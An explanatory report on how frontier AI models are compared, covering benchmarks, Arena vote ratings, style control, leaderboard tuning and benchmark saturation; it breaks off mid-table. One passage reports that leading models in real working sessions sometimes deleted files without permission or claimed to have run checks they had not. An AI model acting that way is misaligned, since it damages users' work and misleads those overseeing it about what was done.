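# Comparing Frontier AI Models with Expert-Level Tests

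## What is being compared, and by which methods

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. Buyers, regulators and researchers compare frontier models, and the outcome depends heavily on who sets the tasks. Two models that ordinary users rate about equally can receive very different ratings on specialists' prompts. *Studying the Frontier*, from the comparison site LMArena, reports that in December 2025 the site's users rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1465. On the site's expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1545 and Grok 4.1 was rated 1440.

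Newer models have since overtaken both. In December 2026 the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models in its profile *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Fable 5.2 scores 65 points on an index that combines nine tests, while the median for comparable models is 40. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects most people to find it no better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

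### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers give it to several models and compare their scores. The benchmarks that matter most here consist of expert-level questions, meaning ones that a trained specialist can write and check but an educated outsider usually cannot. HLE-Diamond, a current example, has 1,000 of these questions and an answer key, which a grader uses to mark the model's replies. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for HLE-Diamond.

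A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and sets its limits. The harness for HLE-Diamond provides one standard instruction and no tools. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of business projects that span several weeks, each model can run code in a sealed environment for up to 500 turns per task. These choices affect scores. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI both run GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks on long professional documents, but they feed the documents to the models in different ways and use different graders. Artificial Analysis therefore warns against comparing its scores directly with Surge AI's.

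Reasoning effort sets how much computation a model may use to think before it answers. It matters enough to have become part of models' names. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from the site formerly called LMArena, has separate entries for "claude-opus-5.5-high" and "claude-opus-5.5-max", and one for "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)", which includes both the effort and the harness.

Safeguards are also part of what is being compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Some testers also let a second model answer when Fable refuses a question. A benchmark score therefore describes a model at a certain effort, in a certain harness, with certain safeguards, and is hard to interpret without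 those details.

One more complication is that a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Testers therefore often repeat each question k times and summarize the attempts in one of two ways. The average accuracy over all attempts is mean@k. The share of questions that the model solved at least once in k attempts is pass@k. Suppose that two models each make four attempts at three questions:

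| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 right | 2 right | 1 right | 7/12 = 58% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Model B | 4 right | 4 right | 0 right | 8/12 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |

Model A scores higher on pass@4 and Model B scores higher on mean@4, based on the same twenty-four answers. Labels for these metrics vary, so it helps to check the formula. For instance, Artificial Analysis uses "pass@1" for an average over several repeats, which is called mean@k here.

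### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about frontier models comes from everyday use and from experts, who write questions in advance, grade professional work, or question a model directly.

| Source of evidence | Who sets the task | Who judges the answer | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Ordinary users, with their own requests | The same users, by their votes or their behavior | A rating and a rank |
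| Expert-written questions | Specialists, in advance | A grader with an answer key | A percentage of correct answers |
| Expert grading of professional work | Specialists, who draw on the work of their field | Specialists, with a rubric or by comparing two pieces of work | Points, a pass rate or a share of comparisons won |
| Expert probing | One specialist, question by question | The same specialist | A written judgment with a transcript |

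Everyday use supplies by far the most data, usually as preference votes. In each vote, a user chooses between two models' answers to the same prompt, normally without knowing which model wrote which. Sites such as Arena convert the votes into ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models by whether users in longer working sessions download the files, retry the request or express disapproval. The expert prompts in the Opus and Grok comparison come from the same users. They make up 5.5% of all prompts, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the site selects them for depth of reasoning and specificity. Assessing the prompt is a weaker guarantee of expertise than checking the person who wrote it.

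Writing questions in advance lets testers give every model the same ones and lets other testers repeat the exercise. But the questions must have short, settled answers, because a grader can only apply an answer key to answers of that kind.

Graded professional work avoids that restriction. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents this as a model for other fields. Few tests rely so fully on experts. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the rubrics (lists of criteria, with points, for marking open-ended answers), but an AI model, GPT-4.1, applies them to the 5,000 conversations. GDPval-AA covers work from 44 occupations, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes, and frontier models compare the submissions.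 Both tests are useful, but experts don't do the marking in either, so readers who see the words "expert evaluation" should check which part the experts did.

In expert probing, a specialist questions a model in conversation and chooses each question based on the last answer. (Machine-learning researchers also use "probing" for reading information out of a model's internal states, a different technique that is not meant here.) Published examples tend to be informal. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, first invited Fable 5.2 to show off with any feat it liked. He then had it try to break into a piece of hardware, set up a company that makes money, rebuild a notoriously hard humanities course and produce new academic research. Mowshowitz relays Mollick's verdict that the model is "almost" artificial general intelligence, or a "jagged" form of it. Such a judgment can cover things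 that no answer key does, but it is one person's judgment on tasks that the same person chose, and it can't be converted into a percentage.

### Ability, reliability and usefulness

People who ask which of two models is better may mean which can do more at its best, which succeeds more consistently, or which would be more useful to a particular person. The answer can differ across these three questions, and much public argument about AI comes from treating evidence about one question as evidence about another.

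Ability is what a model can achieve with generous effort, suitable tools and several tries. Pass@k comes closest to measuring it, and suits a mathematician who can check a proof in an hour and does not mind discarding nine failures to get one success. A company that lets a model process invoices without supervision needs pass^k, which measures how often the model succeeds on every attempt, because each failure does damage. In the example above, Model A answers one-third of the questions correctly all four times, and Model B answers two-thirds of the questions correctly all four times.

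The gap between ability and reliability can be large even on easy material. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Each found the right answer at least once in every family, so they tied at 100% on ability. When the researchers required consistent success across repeats and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Models with identical ability scores can therefore differ by about 12 points in reliability. The figures don't estimate how often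 models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built each family from a prompt that at least one of five trial models had failed.

How useful a model is depends on the user's tasks, budget and patience, and on whether the model will accept the tasks at all. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task on the index it leads, while the median time for comparable models is 13 minutes. Most of those tasks are long, and short requests cost less, but a buyer with thousands of routine jobs may still sensibly choose a weaker model. The kind of work also matters. On GDP.pdf in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded 33.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, a relevant difference for someone who works with long documents all day.

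The way a test counts refusals can greatly change a model's score. The firm Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 93.18% when another Claude model retried the questions that Fable declined, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The higher score is the combined result of two models. The lower score is a poor measure of how much science Fable knows, but a useful indication of what a scientist would get from it without the backup model.

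### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

In the short history of expert tests, models have caught up with each new standard of difficulty. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) appeared in September 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Leading models now score above 90% on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

GPQA followed in November 2023. PhD-level experts wrote its science questions to be "Google-proof", so that searching the web would not give the answer away. On GPQA Diamond, its hardest 198 questions, skilled people from outside the field score only 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, the leading model when GPQA came out, scored 39%, against 70% for experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Artificial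 Analysis gives 65% for the experts, but on either figure models went from barely above the outsiders to far above the experts. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, and GPT-4 was only 14 points above that. By May 2026 Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated", and a lead of a point or two on it now means very little.

Humanity's Last Exam raised the difficulty again. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describes a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, limited to questions that the models of the day had failed. This selection partly explains the low first scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3%. In the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last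 Exam* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, but it used only the 2,158 questions without images, so these scores are not fully comparable with GPT-5's. HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up successor, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge.

The exam's organizers wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to measure that difference. They published 160 questions, of which 100 imitate science olympiad problems and have short answers. The other 60 are research subproblems that would take a PhD scientist at least three to five hours. An AI grader marks the answers to these on a ten-point rubric, and seven points counts as a success. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, solved 77% of the olympiad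 problems and 25% of the research problems. Some of that gap may come from the seven-point threshold. Both sets also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with others, because the team removed or reworked questions that its own models could already answer.

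## What everyday use can and cannot show

The writers of expert tests choose questions for their difficulty. Everyday requests aren't chosen that way, so models that differ greatly on an exam can look alike in ordinary use, or even rank in the opposite order. In Arena's (2026) general ranking for November 22, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort is 113th, twelve places below a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored about nine times as high as GPT-4o. Both results can be right, because the ranking measures which answers people like.

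### How votes become a rating

In Arena's blind votes, users can pick either answer or declare a tie, and they learn the models' names only afterward. Arena can't simply count each model's wins, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model gets one number, its rating, and the method assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often each side wins. If model A's rating is d points higher than model B's, then

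P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 200 gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

To find the ratings, a program starts with a guess for every model and adjusts the guesses until they make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A ends up about 140 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even if no user ever saw the two together. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, so it will be wrong for poetry requests if C writes much better poems than A.

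Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, and a model's rating comes from its match-ups with the other models in the pool, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. A rating of 1500 therefore does not represent a fixed level of skill.

The votes also need cleaning. Arena limits the number of repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It discards votes from people whose choices look arbitrary, and conversations in which users try to identify the model. In May 2026, Arena reported two biases in votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects alongside the ratings, so they don't count toward a model's score.

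The November ranking covers 427 models and 9.24 million votes. Its top fifteen models are within 34 points of each other, from 1527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 1493. By the formula, the first would beat the fifteenth in only 55% of votes. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' index, is eighth with 1502. Claude Opus 4.6, which already led the ranking in Arena's *March 2026* roundup, has 1503, so everyday voters are about as likely to choose the older model as the newer one.

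### What happens on expert prompts

LMArena's analysis of December 2025 compared general and expert ratings for 139 models, all rated at least 1300. It used style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The rating formula turns its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 into expected shares of the votes:

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Opus's lead | Votes Opus should win |
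|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | −5 | 49% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | +105 | 65% |

LMArena describes the change as an "expert advantage" of +85 for Opus and −25 for Grok. Both figures depend on how LMArena lined up the general and expert rating scales, because each scale has an arbitrary zero point. The 110-point change in Opus's lead over Grok is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that alignment.

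Expert prompts make up only 5.5% of the total, so such a difference can disappear from the general ranking. If Opus wins 65% of the expert votes and 49% of all votes, it must win about 48% of the votes on other prompts. The expert prompts therefore raise its overall share by less than one percentage point.

Models that reason before they answer generally did better on expert prompts. Their median advantage was +15, compared with −9 for the others. But Opus 4.5 had a larger advantage without extended reasoning (+85) than with it (+52). Versions of GPT-4o, which many people liked for conversation, lost 29 to 39 points.

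Arena's help page describes its "expert" prompts as the work of expert contributors, but the site selects them by their content. A student who pastes in a difficult exam question could supply an "expert" prompt and then vote on the answers without being able to judge them.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how prompts were selected for an older category, Hard Prompts. An AI model checked over a million prompts against seven criteria, such as domain knowledge, complexity and technical accuracy. The roughly 20% that met at least six criteria counted as hard. "Hello" met none, while a request for a hydroponic solution for lettuce, with the precise amount of each nutrient, met six. The AI model only sorted the prompts, and users still chose the winners. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had rated about level with an early GPT-4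 on English prompts in general, rated well below it on the hard ones.

Scale AI has better information about who is voting. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) analyzes 108,176 side-by-side comparisons by users of Scale's own chat application, with job titles taken from their résumés. Profession affected which models people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for writing style and the topic of the prompt. On coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. The statistical test establishes that profession has an effect, but not that the effect is large, and people who work for Scale may differ from other professionals.

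The same study shows that few ordinary users are specialists. Healthcare professionals asked 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals asked under 4% of the legal ones. Specialists also asked harder questions. The researchers rated 61% of medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 51% of legal professionals'. A ranking based on the general public's "legal" prompts therefore mostly reflects the judgments of people who aren't lawyers, on questions that lawyers would often find easy.

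More recent figures also show that models' rankings change with the type of prompt. In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max Preview ranked tenth on Arena's expert prompts and fifteenth overall. By November 2026, Opus 4.5 had fallen to 54th overall and Grok 4.1 to 69th, while on software prompts alone they ranked 45th and 87th. As in the expert comparison, the two models were much further apart than in the overall ranking, though software is a subject rather than a level of difficulty.

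### Why ordinary use misses differences

A question can distinguish between models only if some of them fail it, and every leading model can handle most everyday requests. Suppose two models answer 90% of a user's requests equally well, and the stronger one wins 80% of the votes on the remaining 10%. It will win 53% of all votes, a lead of only 21 Elo points. Someone who tries a dozen prompts has almost no chance of noticing this difference.

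When GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, posted five prompts with unlabeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and asked his followers to vote. They preferred GPT-4 on four of the five prompts, where GPT-4.5 received between 35% and 43% of the votes. Karpathy himself had preferred GPT-4.5's answers every time. The prompts called for things like jokes and verse, which both models could produce and which have no correct answer.

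In OpenAI's own blind comparisons, reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57.0% of everyday queries, 63.2% of professional queries and 56.8% of creative ones. On Arena's scale these would be leads of 49, 94 and 48 points, so the lead was about twice as large on professional queries as on the others. The difference was bigger still on tests with answer keys. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA, against 53.6% for GPT-4o, and 36.7% on a set of mathematics competition problems, against 9.3%.

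Karpathy's poll is weak evidence about what people prefer in general. Thousands more voters would have made the result more precise for those five prompts, but would not have shown what people prefer on others. In Arena's much larger sample, GPT-4.5 ranks 96th and the original GPT-4 ranks 307th. OpenAI's figures come from the company that was selling the model, and they compare it with GPT-4o, which was newer and better than the original GPT-4. The poll does show that a large difference in ability can be invisible, or even appear reversed, on a few prompts that were not chosen to reveal it.

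#### Answers that users can't check

With harder requests, the people who most need an answer are often the least able to tell whether it is right, and a confident mistake can be as convincing as a correct answer.

In July 2026, Arena measured how closely votes track accuracy. It took about 130,000 comparisons from its text arena, extracted the factual claims that could be checked on the web and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models' accuracy ratings had only a weak positive correlation with their human preference ratings, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave more weight to facts. OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell.

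The accuracy rating covers only claims that the search agents can check, and a model that makes no claims gets a draw against one whose claims are mostly true. Arena therefore offers a combined ranking, in which accuracy counts for 25% by default and votes count for the rest. Still, the weak correlation is a good reason not to treat a vote as a check of correctness.

Even an expert's vote shows only which of two answers the expert judged better, and both may be wrong. Experts are more likely to notice errors in their own field, but they can vote without looking for them, and may not run the code or look up the citation first. Expert prompts make preference votes more informative, but the answers still aren't graded for correctness.

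#### Misjudging one's own work

People can also be wrong about how much a model has helped them, even on work they know well. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in familiar open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterward believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

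The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported follow-up estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although the uncertainty ranges for both figures included no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment.

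The more lasting result is the developers' misjudgment of their own speed. They believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of 39 percentage points on familiar work they had just finished. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't measure how well people can tell two models apart. But if experienced developers can't tell whether a tool is speeding them up, a user's sense that one leading model saves more time than another deserves little weight unless someone has timed the work.

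### Style and tuning for votes

Users also respond to how an answer looks. If people tend to choose longer answers with headings and bullet points, a company can raise a model's rating by making it write that way. Arena's style control tries to remove this effect by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = c × (rating of A − rating of B) + g × (style of A − style of B)

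Here c is a constant that sets the rating scale, and "style" stands for measurable features such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The program estimates g from all the votes together. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings predict, g for length is positive, and the program attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the model. When Arena's developers introduced the method in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

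Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and style control then takes away credit the model earned. It also can't adjust for features nobody has measured, such as flattery. Arena later developed a similar control for emotional tone. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search ranking because style influenced votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A clear layout helps the reader, but it does harm when it hides an error.

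A company can tune a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did in April 2025 when it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for human preference in Arena's ranking. This version differed from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced a change to its own rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that Willison quotes that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version for the top of the ranking, and that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower.

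Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. It found that Arena had let a few large companies test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site's battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from the site's prompts.

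Arena replied that any company could test models before release, and that this wasn't unfair to companies that chose to submit fewer. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show a gain of that size in human votes.

Separating luck from tuning makes the argument easier to settle. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and the random error in each rating is typically 5 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, by luck alone. New votes after the release remove this advantage, and since September 2025 Arena has marked the ratings of models it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones. Arena's reply is reasonable on equal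 access to the rules, but it doesn't address the concern that companies with more tests and more data can learn better what voters like.

In November 2026, a ten-point difference was enough to separate fifth place from eleventh, though it would have mattered little when the leading models were far apart.

### What everyday use reveals

Votes contain information about models' ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to study why users benefit from newer models, and estimated that improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain in coding.

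If a user can't see a difference between two models, there may be none that matters for that user's work. Someone who writes emails and plans trips gains nothing from a model's skill at research mathematics. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about $8 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge), while the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs $0.76. Their Arena ratings are 46 points apart, so users should still prefer the cheaper model's answer about 43% of the time. That makes it a good bargain for many purposes, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two models are nearly equal on problems that these users never set.

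Everyday use also reveals qualities that tests with an answer key don't measure. In its announcement of GPT-4.5, OpenAI compared two replies to a person who was having a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4o replied with a numbered list of six suggestions. GPT-4.5 offered a few sympathetic words and asked whether the person wanted to talk or be distracted. Neither reply contains an error, but many people would strongly prefer one of them. The difference is real, even though OpenAI chose the example to show its new model favorably.

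Some faults appear only in long sessions, when a model has time and tools to do damage. For its Alignment Index, Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 working sessions with real users. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. A short exam question gives a model no chance to do either. Someone who works with a model every day may also learn that it tends to misread vague instructions or forgets a correction an hour later, and can reasonably prefer another model with lower test scores.

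Measuring such qualities from users' behavior is harder than counting votes. Arena's first score for how well models respond to correction looked only at whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to do well, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge. Arena also revised its measure of how reliably models use the command line. The original rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and in October Arena replaced them with an AI judge. A record of a model's failures at work should also include its successes, because a model that gets the hardest jobs will collect the most complaints.

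## How hard questions must be to separate the leading models

The questions that best separate the leading models are harder than everyday requests but not impossible. Every model fails impossible problems, so they separate the models no better than everyday requests do. A simple formula shows how hard the most useful questions are. It is similar to the formula behind Arena's ratings, but it compares a model with a question instead of with another model.

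### The logistic curve

The formula gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance of success = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The model's chance of answering correctly is 50% when C equals D, close to 100% when C is far above D, and close to 0% when C is far below D. A graph of this chance against ability is S-shaped, with a steep middle and flat ends.

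The remaining term, α, is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2. A badly worded question might have low discrimination, because strong models get it wrong about as often as weak ones.

Exam designers have long used such formulas, under the name item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's overall score in place of its chance of answering one question correctly. Real test scores depart from the curve at both ends. Guessing earns 25% on average on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

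Take two models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.5, and questions with α = 1:

| Questions | Difficulty D | Model at 2.0 | Model at 2.5 | Gap in points | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 | about 4,600 |
| Middling | 2.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 | about 250 |
| Very hard | 6 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.1 | about 2,800 |

The last column comes from the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

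n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' true success rates, and n is the number of questions each model must answer. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the middling questions, n is 7.84 × (0.246 + 0.246) / 0.124², or about 250. The formula assumes that each model gets an independent random sample of questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one usually requires fewer questions.

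Middling questions separate the two models best, even though luck matters most when a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The gap between the models is about 18 times as wide on the middling questions as on the easy ones, and the formula squares the gap, which far outweighs the extra luck.

This is the statistical reason to use expert-level questions. When leading models can answer almost anything an educated outsider would think to ask, only specialists can write questions hard enough to put them on the steep part of the curve. By the same arithmetic, questions can also be too hard. A test that every model fails needs about eleven times as many questions as the middling test to separate these two models.

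To separate two models half a unit apart, a test needs about 250 questions if their average score is 50%, 390 if it is 80%, 700 if it is 90% and 1,300 if it is 95%. Averages of 20%, 10% and 5% require the same numbers of questions as 80%, 90% and 95%, respectively. Someone building a test can therefore aim for average scores anywhere between 20% and 80% without needing many more questions.

An average score near 50% isn't enough to ensure that a test separates the models, though. If half of a test consists of the easy questions in the table and the other half of the very hard ones, the weaker model scores 50.0% and the stronger one 50.9%. The scores are so close because hardly any of the questions are near the models' level. This is why Ho and colleagues treat a benchmark's α as a measure of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, since a wider spread makes the curve flatter.

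High discrimination also has a drawback. If α were 2 instead of 1, about 60 questions of middling difficulty would be enough to separate the two models, but the easy test would need about 80,000. A highly discriminating test separates models near its difficulty very well but is nearly useless for others. Epoch AI points out that models improve quickly, so their scores stay in the middle range of any one test only briefly.

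### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Small tests saturate sooner. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if one model's true success rate is 92%, a better model's must be about 98% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar scores at a lower level, the paper calls the benchmark "stagnated", because better models may still get measurably different scores on it. The definition doesn't consider human performance, so a benchmark can remain unsaturated after models outscore human experts,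 provided the top models still differ measurably from one another.

For each benchmark, the researchers divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck. They then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks counted as highly saturated, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

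"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on debatable choices. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. A test with 1,000 questions therefore counts as having about 32, and if its best model scores 90%, it counts as saturated when the fifth-best model is within about five points. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order from most to least saturated changed much less. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

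The study found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, as the logistic curve would predict if experts write harder questions. Neither keeping the test data private nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference. Larger tests were also less saturated, but partly because the index counts the same gap as more significant on a larger test.

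The finding about private data is tentative because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a considerable benefit. Privacy also helps prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can make a score misleading long before the benchmark saturates. A private test can give accurate scores and still be too easy to separate the leading models.

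Saturation is not always a failure. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark measures a skill well, scores near the ceiling may simply mean that models have mastered that skill. A test that models max out on the day of its release can't show which of them is best, but Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that it is still worth having because it shows whether they can do those tasks.

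### How Artificial Analysis replaces its tests

Tests of frontier models can need replacing within months. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks in its index, with a newer version that would "better separate frontier models". By September it had replaced that version too.

GPQA Diamond lasted much longer. Burnham thinks models only really saturated it about two years after its release, partly because of the effort that went into it. Many experts reviewed each question, and they tried one another's questions to confirm that, for example, physicists found the chemistry hard. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index on September 4, 2026, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". One of the tests added that day was GDP.pdf, which even the best models mostly failed.

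The next month, HLE-Diamond replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The best scores on the original had been around 55% that summer, which would normally be excellent for separating models. But a test with faulty questions has a "noise ceiling", a level above which the faults hold scores down more than the models' limits do. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, cites this ceiling as the reason for another successor, HLE-Rolling, which is continually updated. By September, its makers had corrected it using feedback from outside experts and replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back.

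CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, went from nearly too hard to partly too easy within a year. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that when CritPt was added to the index in January 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 11.6%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6%. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was fewer than two problems. Several models solved nothing, so the test couldn't rank them.

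In October, Artificial Analysis switched to a revised version, CritPt v2. Seven frontier models had solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five of their attempts, so Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 in its index. Better models explain only part of the change in scores since January, because the revision also corrected unclear and mistaken problems, and models can now run code while they work.

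Leaving out the easy problems makes differences between models look larger without adding evidence. Suppose two models both solve all 30 easy problems on a 70-problem test, and their totals are 56 and 49, or 80% and 70%. On the 40 hard problems alone, they solve 26 and 19, or 65% and 47.5%. The gap grows from 10 to 17.5 percentage points, but it is still a difference of seven problems. The shorter test is also worse for comparing weaker models, some of which might solve only part of the easy group. New hard problems would supply more evidence, but they take experts' time to write.

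Burnham suggests that developers avoid wasting that time by first releasing a few of the harder questions from a planned benchmark as a "trial balloon". If models solve them, the team can change its plans before spending six months writing the rest.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

As tests come and go, it becomes hard to compare models that never took the same ones. The logistic curve offers a solution, provided that some models took both tests. Suppose that α = 1 for an easy test and a hard test, and that the easy test's difficulty is set at 0:

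| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | no score (predicted: 12%) | 1 |
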